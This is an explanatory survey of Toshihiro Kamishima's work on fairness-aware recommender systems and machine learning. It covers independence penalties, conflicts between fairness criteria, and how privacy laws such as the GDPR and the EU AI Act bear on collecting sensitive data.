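Recommenders tend to suggest popular items more often than others. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting Popularity Bias by Enhancing Recommendation Neutrality*, treated popularity as the sensitive feature. They used 8.2 million ratings of 48,794 films from the website Flixster and separated the 1% of films with the most ratings from the rest. Those films received 47% of all ratings.

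The ordinary model predicted higher ratings for popular films. With mean matching at η = 100, the distributions of predicted ratings for popular and other films became much closer, and the average error stayed near the ordinary model's 0.652. But popularity bias concerns which films are recommended, and the experiment did not test whether less popular films appeared in more recommendations.

### Correcting predictions afterwards

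In *Model-Based Approaches for Independence-Enhanced Recommendation* (2016), Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues tried building independence into the structure of a probabilistic model related to topic models, instead of adding a penalty. Their motivating example was matching job applicants with employers without regard to gender or race.

The same year, Kamishima and Akaho, in *Independence Enhanced Recommender System by a Post-Process Approach*, tried something simpler. They trained an ordinary model and then shifted and stretched each group's predictions to give both groups the same average and spread:

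new rating = overall mean + (overall spread / group spread) × (old rating − group mean).

Suppose predictions for old films average 3.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and predictions for all films average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. An old film with a predicted rating of 4.4 then gets an adjusted rating of 3.6 + (0.6/0.5) × (4.4 − 3.9) = 4.2.

They compared this with mean matching on a million MovieLens ratings, the Flixster data and Kamishima's sushi survey. In the table, "error" is the average size of the mistake in a predicted rating, and "dependence" is the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves, which is zero if the distributions are identical.

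| Data and sensitive feature | Ordinary model: error | Dependence | Mean matching: error | Dependence | Corrected afterwards: error | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, film's age | 0.687 | 0.1662 | 0.697 | 0.0271 | 0.696 | 0.0174 |
| MovieLens, user's gender | 0.691 | 0.0319 | 0.694 | 0.0050 | 0.692 | 0.0047 |
| Flixster, popularity | 0.645 | 0.1416 | 0.653 | 0.0165 | 0.650 | 0.0280 |
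| Sushi, teenager or not | 0.918 | 0.2445 | 0.926 | 0.0256 | 0.915 | 0.0462 |
| Sushi, user's gender | 0.922 | 0.0739 | 0.925 | 0.0321 | 0.925 | 0.0235 |
| Sushi, seafood or not | 0.908 | 0.3306 | 0.925 | 0.2002 | 0.912 | 0.2291 |

Each of the two methods came closer to independence in three of the six cases, but correcting afterwards was at least as accurate in all six, which fits the results of Kamishima's classifier experiments. The results were generally good except for seafood, where neither method removed even half of the dependence. This may be because the predictions for seafood and other sushi differ in the shape of their distributions as well as in their averages.

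### The 2018 paper

Mean matching can leave predictions dependent on the chosen feature. If a system predicts 3.5 for every new film, and 2.5 or 4.5 equally often for old ones, the averages are equal and the penalty is zero, but anyone who sees a prediction of 4.5 can tell that the film is old.

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation Independence*, closed this gap with penalties that also take account of the variance. They presented the work at the first FAT* conference, a new meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency. One of the new penalties treats each group's predictions as a bell curve and measures how far apart the two curves are, using the Bhattacharyya distance. For means m₀ and m₁ and variances v₀ and v₁, this is

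¼ (m₀ − m₁)² / (v₀ + v₁) + ½ ln( (v₀ + v₁) / (2√(v₀v₁)) ).

The first part is zero when the means are equal, and the second is zero when the variances are equal. Another penalty uses mutual information again but calculates it from normal distributions, which avoids the slow search used in 2012. In experiments, the new penalties removed sensitive information more effectively than mean matching did, and they did not make the computation more complex.

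### Equal scores, unequal lists

All these methods deal with predicted ratings, but most recommenders show people a short list of the items with the highest scores. In a 2017 workshop paper, *Considerations on Recommendation Independence for a Find-Good-Items Task*, Kamishima and Akaho found that the penalty made the scores more independent of the sensitive feature but was not suitable for making the ranked list independent of it.

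An invented example shows how this can happen. A system predicts ratings of 5, 3, 3 and 3 for four old films and 4, 4, 4 and 2 for four new ones. Both groups have an average of 3.5 and a variance of 0.75, so even the 2018 penalties based on bell curves would be zero. But the film with the highest prediction is old, while the top four are one old film and three new ones. The penalties are calculated from all the predictions, but a recommendation list depends only on the highest.

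The result limits what the earlier experiments show, including the one on popularity, because a user who sees only the top ten items may notice little change. Kamishima and Akaho concluded that ranked lists need their own definition of independence. Later researchers studied the order itself, including Beutel, Chen and colleagues at Google, who proposed measuring fairness by comparing items two at a time in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019).

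### When tastes differ

Sirui Yao and Bert Huang raised a more basic objection in *Beyond Parity* (2017). If two groups really have different tastes, equal predictions for both will be wrong. Suppose women rate a film 4 on average and men rate it 3. A system that predicts 3.5 for everyone satisfies independence, but it underestimates women's ratings by half a point and overestimates men's by the same amount. Yao and Huang proposed four measures that compare the two groups' prediction errors instead. By the simplest measure, this system has an unfairness of 1, while one that predicts 4 for women and 3 for men has an unfairness of 0.

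In Kamishima's approach, the user or analyst chooses the sensitive feature, so nobody has to remove a difference in taste that they want to keep. This works well for a person who asks a film site to ignore release dates and accepts slightly worse predictions. It is less convincing when a company chooses gender for its users, who then get worse predictions they did not ask for. The company would need a separate reason to think the difference should not count, as it might have for job advertisements.

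The measures in *Beyond Parity* treat recorded ratings as people's true preferences. If women give technical courses low ratings partly because others have discouraged them, a system that predicts those ratings perfectly would still count as fair.

Kamishima had already faced this problem with classifiers, for which he had to invent data with known fair labels. From 2018 to 2021 he led a project on fairness and crowdsourcing with Yukino Baba and Hisashi Kashima, according to KAKEN. The team used crowdsourcing, giving small tasks to many people online, to collect judgements affected by different cognitive biases. *Preliminary Investigation on the Stability of Bias-aware Classifiers* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2021) used such data to examine stability. Stability here means how similar a classifier's predictions are when only the source of the bias differs. For example, if people tend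 to favour the first of two options they see, a stable classifier trained on their choices would predict the same preference in either order. An English version, *Preliminary Experiments to Examine the Stability of Bias-Aware Techniques*, appeared the same year.

### A claim to be first

Kamishima says he was the first to develop fairness-aware recommender systems, in 2012. This is plausible if fairness means limiting the influence of a sensitive feature. The 2013 paper cites earlier work on fair classifiers and association rules but none on fair recommenders, although authors are not neutral judges of whether their own work came first. The claim is too strong if fairness is defined more broadly, because designers of group recommenders, which might choose a film for a family to watch together, had tried to be fair to each member years earlier. The 2012 system was mainly a response to the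 filter bubble, though it borrowed its method from his fairness research.

### Workshops and the multistakeholder survey

Kamishima also helped organize a series of workshops on responsible recommendation at RecSys. The first, in Como in 2017, was called FATREC. He was the first-named organizer of the second, a full-day meeting in Vancouver in October 2018, which Kamishima, Schwab and Ekstrand (2018) summarized in *2nd FATREC Workshop*. The series skipped 2019, returned in 2020 as FAccTRec and ran every year to 2025. dblp lists Kamishima as a co-author of the workshop summaries for 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024, and Ekstrand, Kamishima and colleagues (2025) wrote the next, *FAccTRec 2025*.

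The eighth FAccTRec workshop took place in Prague on 26 September 2025 and invited papers on the ethical, social and legal issues of recommendation. The series' list of meetings includes a ninth at RecSys 2026, marked with a question mark. It is unclear whether it took place, and the series does not appear to have a web page for 2026.

Through this community Kamishima joined a wider effort to study recommenders from more than the user's point of view. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) criticized academic research for its "single-minded focus on the user". A hotel booking site, for example, also has to consider the hotels and its own income. The paper's eight authors included Kamishima and people from eBay, Expedia and Accenture, and they published a survey of the subject in 2020. Kamishima's interest in fair treatment of suppliers fits this approach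 better than it fits the filter bubble, because a supplier cares about how it is treated across all users.

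## Fairness criteria, privacy law and his public views, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019 Kamishima has published few new algorithms. He has mostly explained the field and studied how its competing definitions of fairness relate to one another. In July 2026 he drew on that work to criticize AI and privacy rules.

### Surveys, tutorials and translations

Kamishima's largest works for Japanese readers are translations. According to KAKEN, he co-supervised the 888-page translation of Hastie and colleagues' textbook and translated *The Master Algorithm*, which runs to 522 pages in Japanese.

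Kamishima at first presented his work on fairness mainly to other specialists. In *Advances in the Technologies of Fairness-aware Data Mining*, Kamishima (2017) recalled that only one workshop had dealt with the subject when he surveyed it in 2013, and listed several that had started since. Later he also addressed programmers, engineers and statisticians. KAKEN lists a 2019 survey with Junpei Komiyama, tutorials in 2022 and 2023, and a seminar on applied statistics in 2025. Kamishima (2025) also published a 19-page journal survey, *Fairness-aware Machine Learning*.

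His tutorials rely heavily on real cases. The slides for one at a symposium on image sensing, *機械学習と公平性* (2023), include Latanya Sweeney's study of online advertisements, which found that adverts hinting at an arrest record appeared more often beside searches for names common among Black Americans. The advertiser's system had no data on race, but it chose texts by surname and favoured those that people clicked, so it reproduced the prejudices of the people clicking. In another case, IBM's software misjudged the gender of 34.7% of darker-skinned women in a set of photographs, compared with 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. After IBM changed its training data and algorithm, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell to 3.5%.

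### Machine learning as a tool

In 2019 Kamishima wrote an essay for the journal of the Physical Society of Japan on what had and had not changed in machine learning. He used AlphaGo, the program that beat a top professional at Go in 2016, to argue that progress had come from many accumulated results rather than one breakthrough.

Three limits had not changed. Nobody can directly measure how well a program will do on cases it has never seen. No single method is best for every problem, a result known as the no free lunch theorem. The ugly duckling theorem, which he had cited in his 2012 work on recommenders, still rules out complete neutrality. He stressed that these limits apply to all reasoning from examples, including people's.

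He also warned that a program improves whatever measure its users choose, and that this measure is often a substitute for what they want. A shop, for example, wants satisfied customers but can only measure purchases. In a competition to predict cancer from breast scans, entrants did well by using patients' ID numbers, because many hospitals had assigned them according to the patient's condition. That information would not have been available in real use.

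In the essay, Kamishima also doubted that machine learning could fully automate the building of scientific theories. He submitted it in August 2018, so his doubt is weak evidence about what AI can do now. KAKEN lists a second overview of the field from 2019, which he wrote with Hisashi Kashima.

At a symposium in January 2020, Kamishima called machine learning a tool whose users decide what it predicts and which data it learns from. He drew on the economist Sendhil Mullainathan's argument that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. In one study of human bias, researchers sent employers CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. CVs with white-sounding names led to interviews 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. Gathering such evidence can take months, and training does little to correct the bias.

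Mullainathan's example of a biased algorithm was a system for allocating medical care that affected about 100 million Americans. It used medical spending to measure how ill people were. Because spending also depended on income, and therefore on race, the system favoured white patients. The bias came from this single design choice, which the developers could change.

The argument holds only if somebody can examine the design, so Kamishima urged developers to record what a model is for and how they tested it. He cited a US case in which a judge rejected a plea deal for one year in prison and imposed two because the defendant had a high score for risk of reoffending. After the score's developer testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, the judge reduced the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would have given without the score.

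Kamishima does not appear to have published any views on generative AI, AI safety or catastrophic risk.

### The causal-graph project

From April 2021 to March 2025, Kamishima led a project on causal graphs and fairness with Yukino Baba of the University of Tokyo and Manabu Kuroki of Yokohama National University. A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. According to KAKEN's *Fairness-aware Machine Learing Based on the Modification of Causal Graphs*, the team planned to rewrite these tables so that features such as race or gender no longer affected a decision. It also planned to test the idea on crowdsourced data, including people's responses to optical illusions that depend on several factors at once.

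In KAKEN's report for fiscal 2022, Kamishima attributed delays in the experiments partly to the pandemic. A year later he wrote that theoretical problems with the experimental design had held up data collection. The three journal papers in the 2023 report are by Kuroki and others, on estimating causal effects. Kamishima's own work that year examined which fairness criteria are mutually exclusive and which are equivalent.

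### Four criteria as independence statements

He presented this subject to an international audience in Seoul on 5 July 2026, at a session alongside ICML, a leading machine learning conference. He discussed four criteria, each a statement about independence. In the table, Y is the true outcome, such as whether a person repays a loan. Ŷ is the prediction or decision, S is the sensitive feature, and X is everything else known about the person. The sign ⫫ means "is independent of".

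| Criterion | Condition | Meaning for loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | Ŷ ⫫ S, given X | Applicants who differ only in S have the same chance of approval |
| Statistical parity | Ŷ ⫫ S | Every group has the same approval rate |
| Equalized odds | Ŷ ⫫ S, given Y | Among people who would repay, every group has the same approval rate, and likewise among people who would not |
| Sufficiency | Y ⫫ S, given Ŷ | Approved applicants are equally likely to repay in every group, and so are refused ones |

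Equalized odds and sufficiency rely on the recorded outcomes being fair. Parity ignores those outcomes.

Kamishima linked parity to a 1977 US Supreme Court case about the hiring of teachers, *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. He described its test as a comparison between a workforce and the general population, but the Court wanted a comparison with qualified teachers in the local labour market. The Court's test is closer to a fifth condition in his 2017 survey, which permits differences that a legitimate factor explains. Suppose 80 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men apply to study medicine, and the rest apply to study engineering. Medicine admits 10% of its applicants and engineering admits 50%. As a result, 18% of the women and 42% of the men get in, although each faculty treats both sexes alike. Parity counts this as unfair, but the fifth condition does not if the choice of faculty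 is a legitimate factor.

### Treating like cases alike

The principle of treating like cases alike, which goes back to Aristotle, is the basis of individual fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it a mathematical form. They assumed a distance d that measures how different two people are. A system M converts each person's data into a new form for making decisions, and the results must be no further apart than the people were:

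d°(M(x₁), M(x₂)) ≤ d(x₁, x₂).

Kamishima (2023), in *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness*, proposed a simpler condition. Two people are alike if all their non-sensitive features are the same, and their predictions must then follow the same distribution whatever their sensitive feature is:

Pr[Ŷ | S, x] = Pr[Ŷ | x] for every x.

This is exactly the condition for fairness through unawareness. Kamishima mainly claimed that it is compatible with the 2011 definition but more flexible. Developers can apply it during training or to a finished model, whereas the 2011 method transforms the data first. They can also make individual versions of other criteria by adding "given X".

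A rule can meet Kamishima's condition and still violate the 2011 definition. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who earns at least 4 million yen and nobody else. The rule ignores gender, so it meets Kamishima's condition. But applicants who earn 3,999,999 and 4,000,000 yen get opposite answers, which the 2011 definition would forbid if the distance between the two applicants is small. Kamishima acknowledged that his version covers only people with identical features, and suggested a softer condition for people with similar ones.

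The new individual criteria also add little when a model uses only X. Individual equalized odds, Ŷ ⫫ S given Y and X, then holds automatically because S does not affect the prediction once X is known. Individual sufficiency, Y ⫫ S given Ŷ and X, depends on whether people with the same X but different S repay equally often, which changing the model cannot affect.

### Which criteria conflict

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 60 in the first group would repay but only 30 in the second. In both groups, a bank approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, which satisfies equalized odds. It approves 56 people in the first group, of whom 48 (86%) repay, and 38 in the second, of whom 24 (63%) repay. Sufficiency fails because these repayment rates differ, and parity fails because the approval rates, 56% and 38%, also differ.

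Choosing different rates would not help much. If t is the approval rate for people who would repay and f is the rate for those who would not, a group's overall approval rate is f + (t − f) × the proportion who would repay. When that proportion differs between groups, equalized odds and parity can both hold only if t = f, which means that approval does not depend on whether someone would repay.

Parity and sufficiency conflict for another reason. If both groups have the same approval rate, and approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, as do refused applicants, then the groups must have the same overall repayment rate. In *The impossibility of “fairness”*, Miconi (2017) found that measures like equalized odds and sufficiency cannot hold together when the groups' outcome rates differ, unless the predictor is perfect or gives everyone the same answer.

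This was the issue in the dispute over COMPAS, the risk score in the sentencing case. The news organization ProPublica pointed out that COMPAS did not satisfy equalized odds, and the score's developer replied that it satisfied sufficiency.

A model can satisfy both unawareness and sufficiency if X already contains everything that S could reveal about repayment and the model reports the probability of repayment given X. Kamishima's statement that almost all the criteria exclude one another is therefore right for the three group criteria when repayment rates differ, but it does not always hold for unawareness.

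### Unawareness and parity together

In Seoul, Kamishima said that neither AI nor people can satisfy unawareness and statistical parity at the same time. He argued that both can hold only if X is independent of S, which is unrealistic when X contains many features, or if Ŷ is independent of X, which amounts to guessing. His 2023 slides had made the slightly weaker claim that the combination is "unrealistic or meaningless".

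The argument is correct if X is a single yes-or-no feature. Say the feature is living in a certain district, and let a be the chance of approval for residents and b the chance for everyone else. Unawareness means that a and b are the same for both groups. If a proportion q₁ of one group and q₀ of the other live in the district, the difference between the groups' approval rates is

(a − b) × (q₁ − q₀).

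This is zero only if the bank ignores the district (a = b) or the district is unrelated to the group (q₁ = q₀). With a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and proportions of 70% and 40%, the approval rates are 65% and 50%.

With more features, the argument fails. Suppose the bank also knows whether applicants have ever missed a payment, and half of each group have. It ignores the district and lends to everyone who has never missed a payment. The bank does not use S, so unawareness holds, and it approves 50% of each group, so parity holds too. Yet X is still related to S because it includes the district, and the decisions are better than guesses if past payments predict future ones.

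The general condition shows why the simple case is misleading. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, let g(x) be the chance of approval for a person with features x. Parity requires only that

Σ g(x) × (Pr[x | S = 1] − Pr[x | S = 0]) = 0,

where the sum covers all possible values of x. This is one equation, however many values x can take. With two values, only constant approval rates solve it unless X is independent of S. With three or more, other solutions always exist, though the available ones may predict badly.

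Kamishima had described a predictor of this kind in 2012, when he and his colleagues defended the prejudice remover by arguing that it could rely less on features related to gender and more on unrelated ones. A model that used only unrelated features would satisfy both criteria, provided that those features were also unrelated to gender in combination.

In *On the Impossibility of Formal Fairness Criteria*, Kamishima (2023) argued that the criteria are incompatible with one another even when relaxed. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes other researchers' proposals to resolve the conflict by relaxing the criteria. In the district example, allowing a gap of five percentage points would let a and b differ by up to 0.17. This helps somewhat, but the bank still could not make much use of the district.

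Finding features unrelated to race, or checking that approval rates are equal across racial groups, requires data on race. Kamishima's definition of unawareness bars access to S (here, race) in both training and use, so a developer who follows it strictly might reach parity by luck but could not confirm it.

However, his formula, Ŷ ⫫ S given X, is weaker than his definition in words. It holds for any model whose decisions depend only on X, even if the developer used S in training. In 2017, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues published a method for training such a model. It limits the covariance between the sensitive feature and each person's distance from the line that separates approval from refusal, and the finished model does not need that feature. Kamishima's 2017 survey cites an earlier version, and his 2023 tutorial includes another method in which the predictor receives only X while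 a second program estimates S from its predictions.

These methods have drawbacks. Zero covariance does not guarantee equal approval rates, for much the same reason that equal average probabilities did not guarantee them in Kamishima's experiments. A model may also learn to use substitutes for S. If more women than men have taken career breaks, the model might favour applicants who took them, which would help women on average but not women who never took one.

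### Privacy law

Kamishima told the Seoul audience that hiding sensitive information can satisfy only one fairness criterion, unawareness. He said that every other criterion requires collecting that information, and that some regulations overlook this. He discussed the EU, Japan and Canada, but none of them clearly has a rule that requires meeting another criterion without collecting the information.

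His statement that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits collecting sensitive information is too broad. Article 9 restricts data on race, religion, health and certain other matters, but not gender or age. It also allows exceptions, including explicit consent and substantial public interest. A bank could therefore ask applicants for permission to use their race to check its model, though those who agree might differ from those who refuse.

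Kamishima thinks the EU's AI Act has resolved the conflict by overriding the GDPR, but the GDPR still applies alongside the Act. He quoted Article 10(5)(f), which only requires developers to record why they needed the data. The permission is in the opening words of Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk AI systems process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

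The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic data, are inadequate for the purpose, and the provider must delete the protected data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The deletion requirement suits methods that need S only in training, but a version of the prejudice remover that used race would need every applicant's race for as long as it was in use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems, and to companies that use AI systems as well as those that build them.

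Kamishima also quoted a note in the Japanese government's voluntary AI guidelines for business. According to the note, bias can remain after a developer removes race or gender from the data, because other information may reveal them. To him, this seemed to be a request for statistical parity without the use of sensitive information. But the words he quoted only describe the red-lining effect, which he had been warning about since 2011. They do not name a fairness criterion or forbid developers to use sensitive data.

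His Canadian example was Bill C-36, a privacy bill then under discussion. He said it would let developers recover sensitive information from anonymized data to test for fairness, but not use it when making decisions. He concluded that only unawareness would remain possible. He added that he did not know Canadian AI regulation, had asked Google's chatbot Gemini, and might be wrong. His account is therefore poor evidence of what the bill requires.

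Even if it is accurate, the conclusion does not follow. If the bill allowed sensitive data in training, developers could use a method like Zafar's. If it allowed such data only in testing, they could train several models without it, compare the approval rates and keep one that treats the groups equally.
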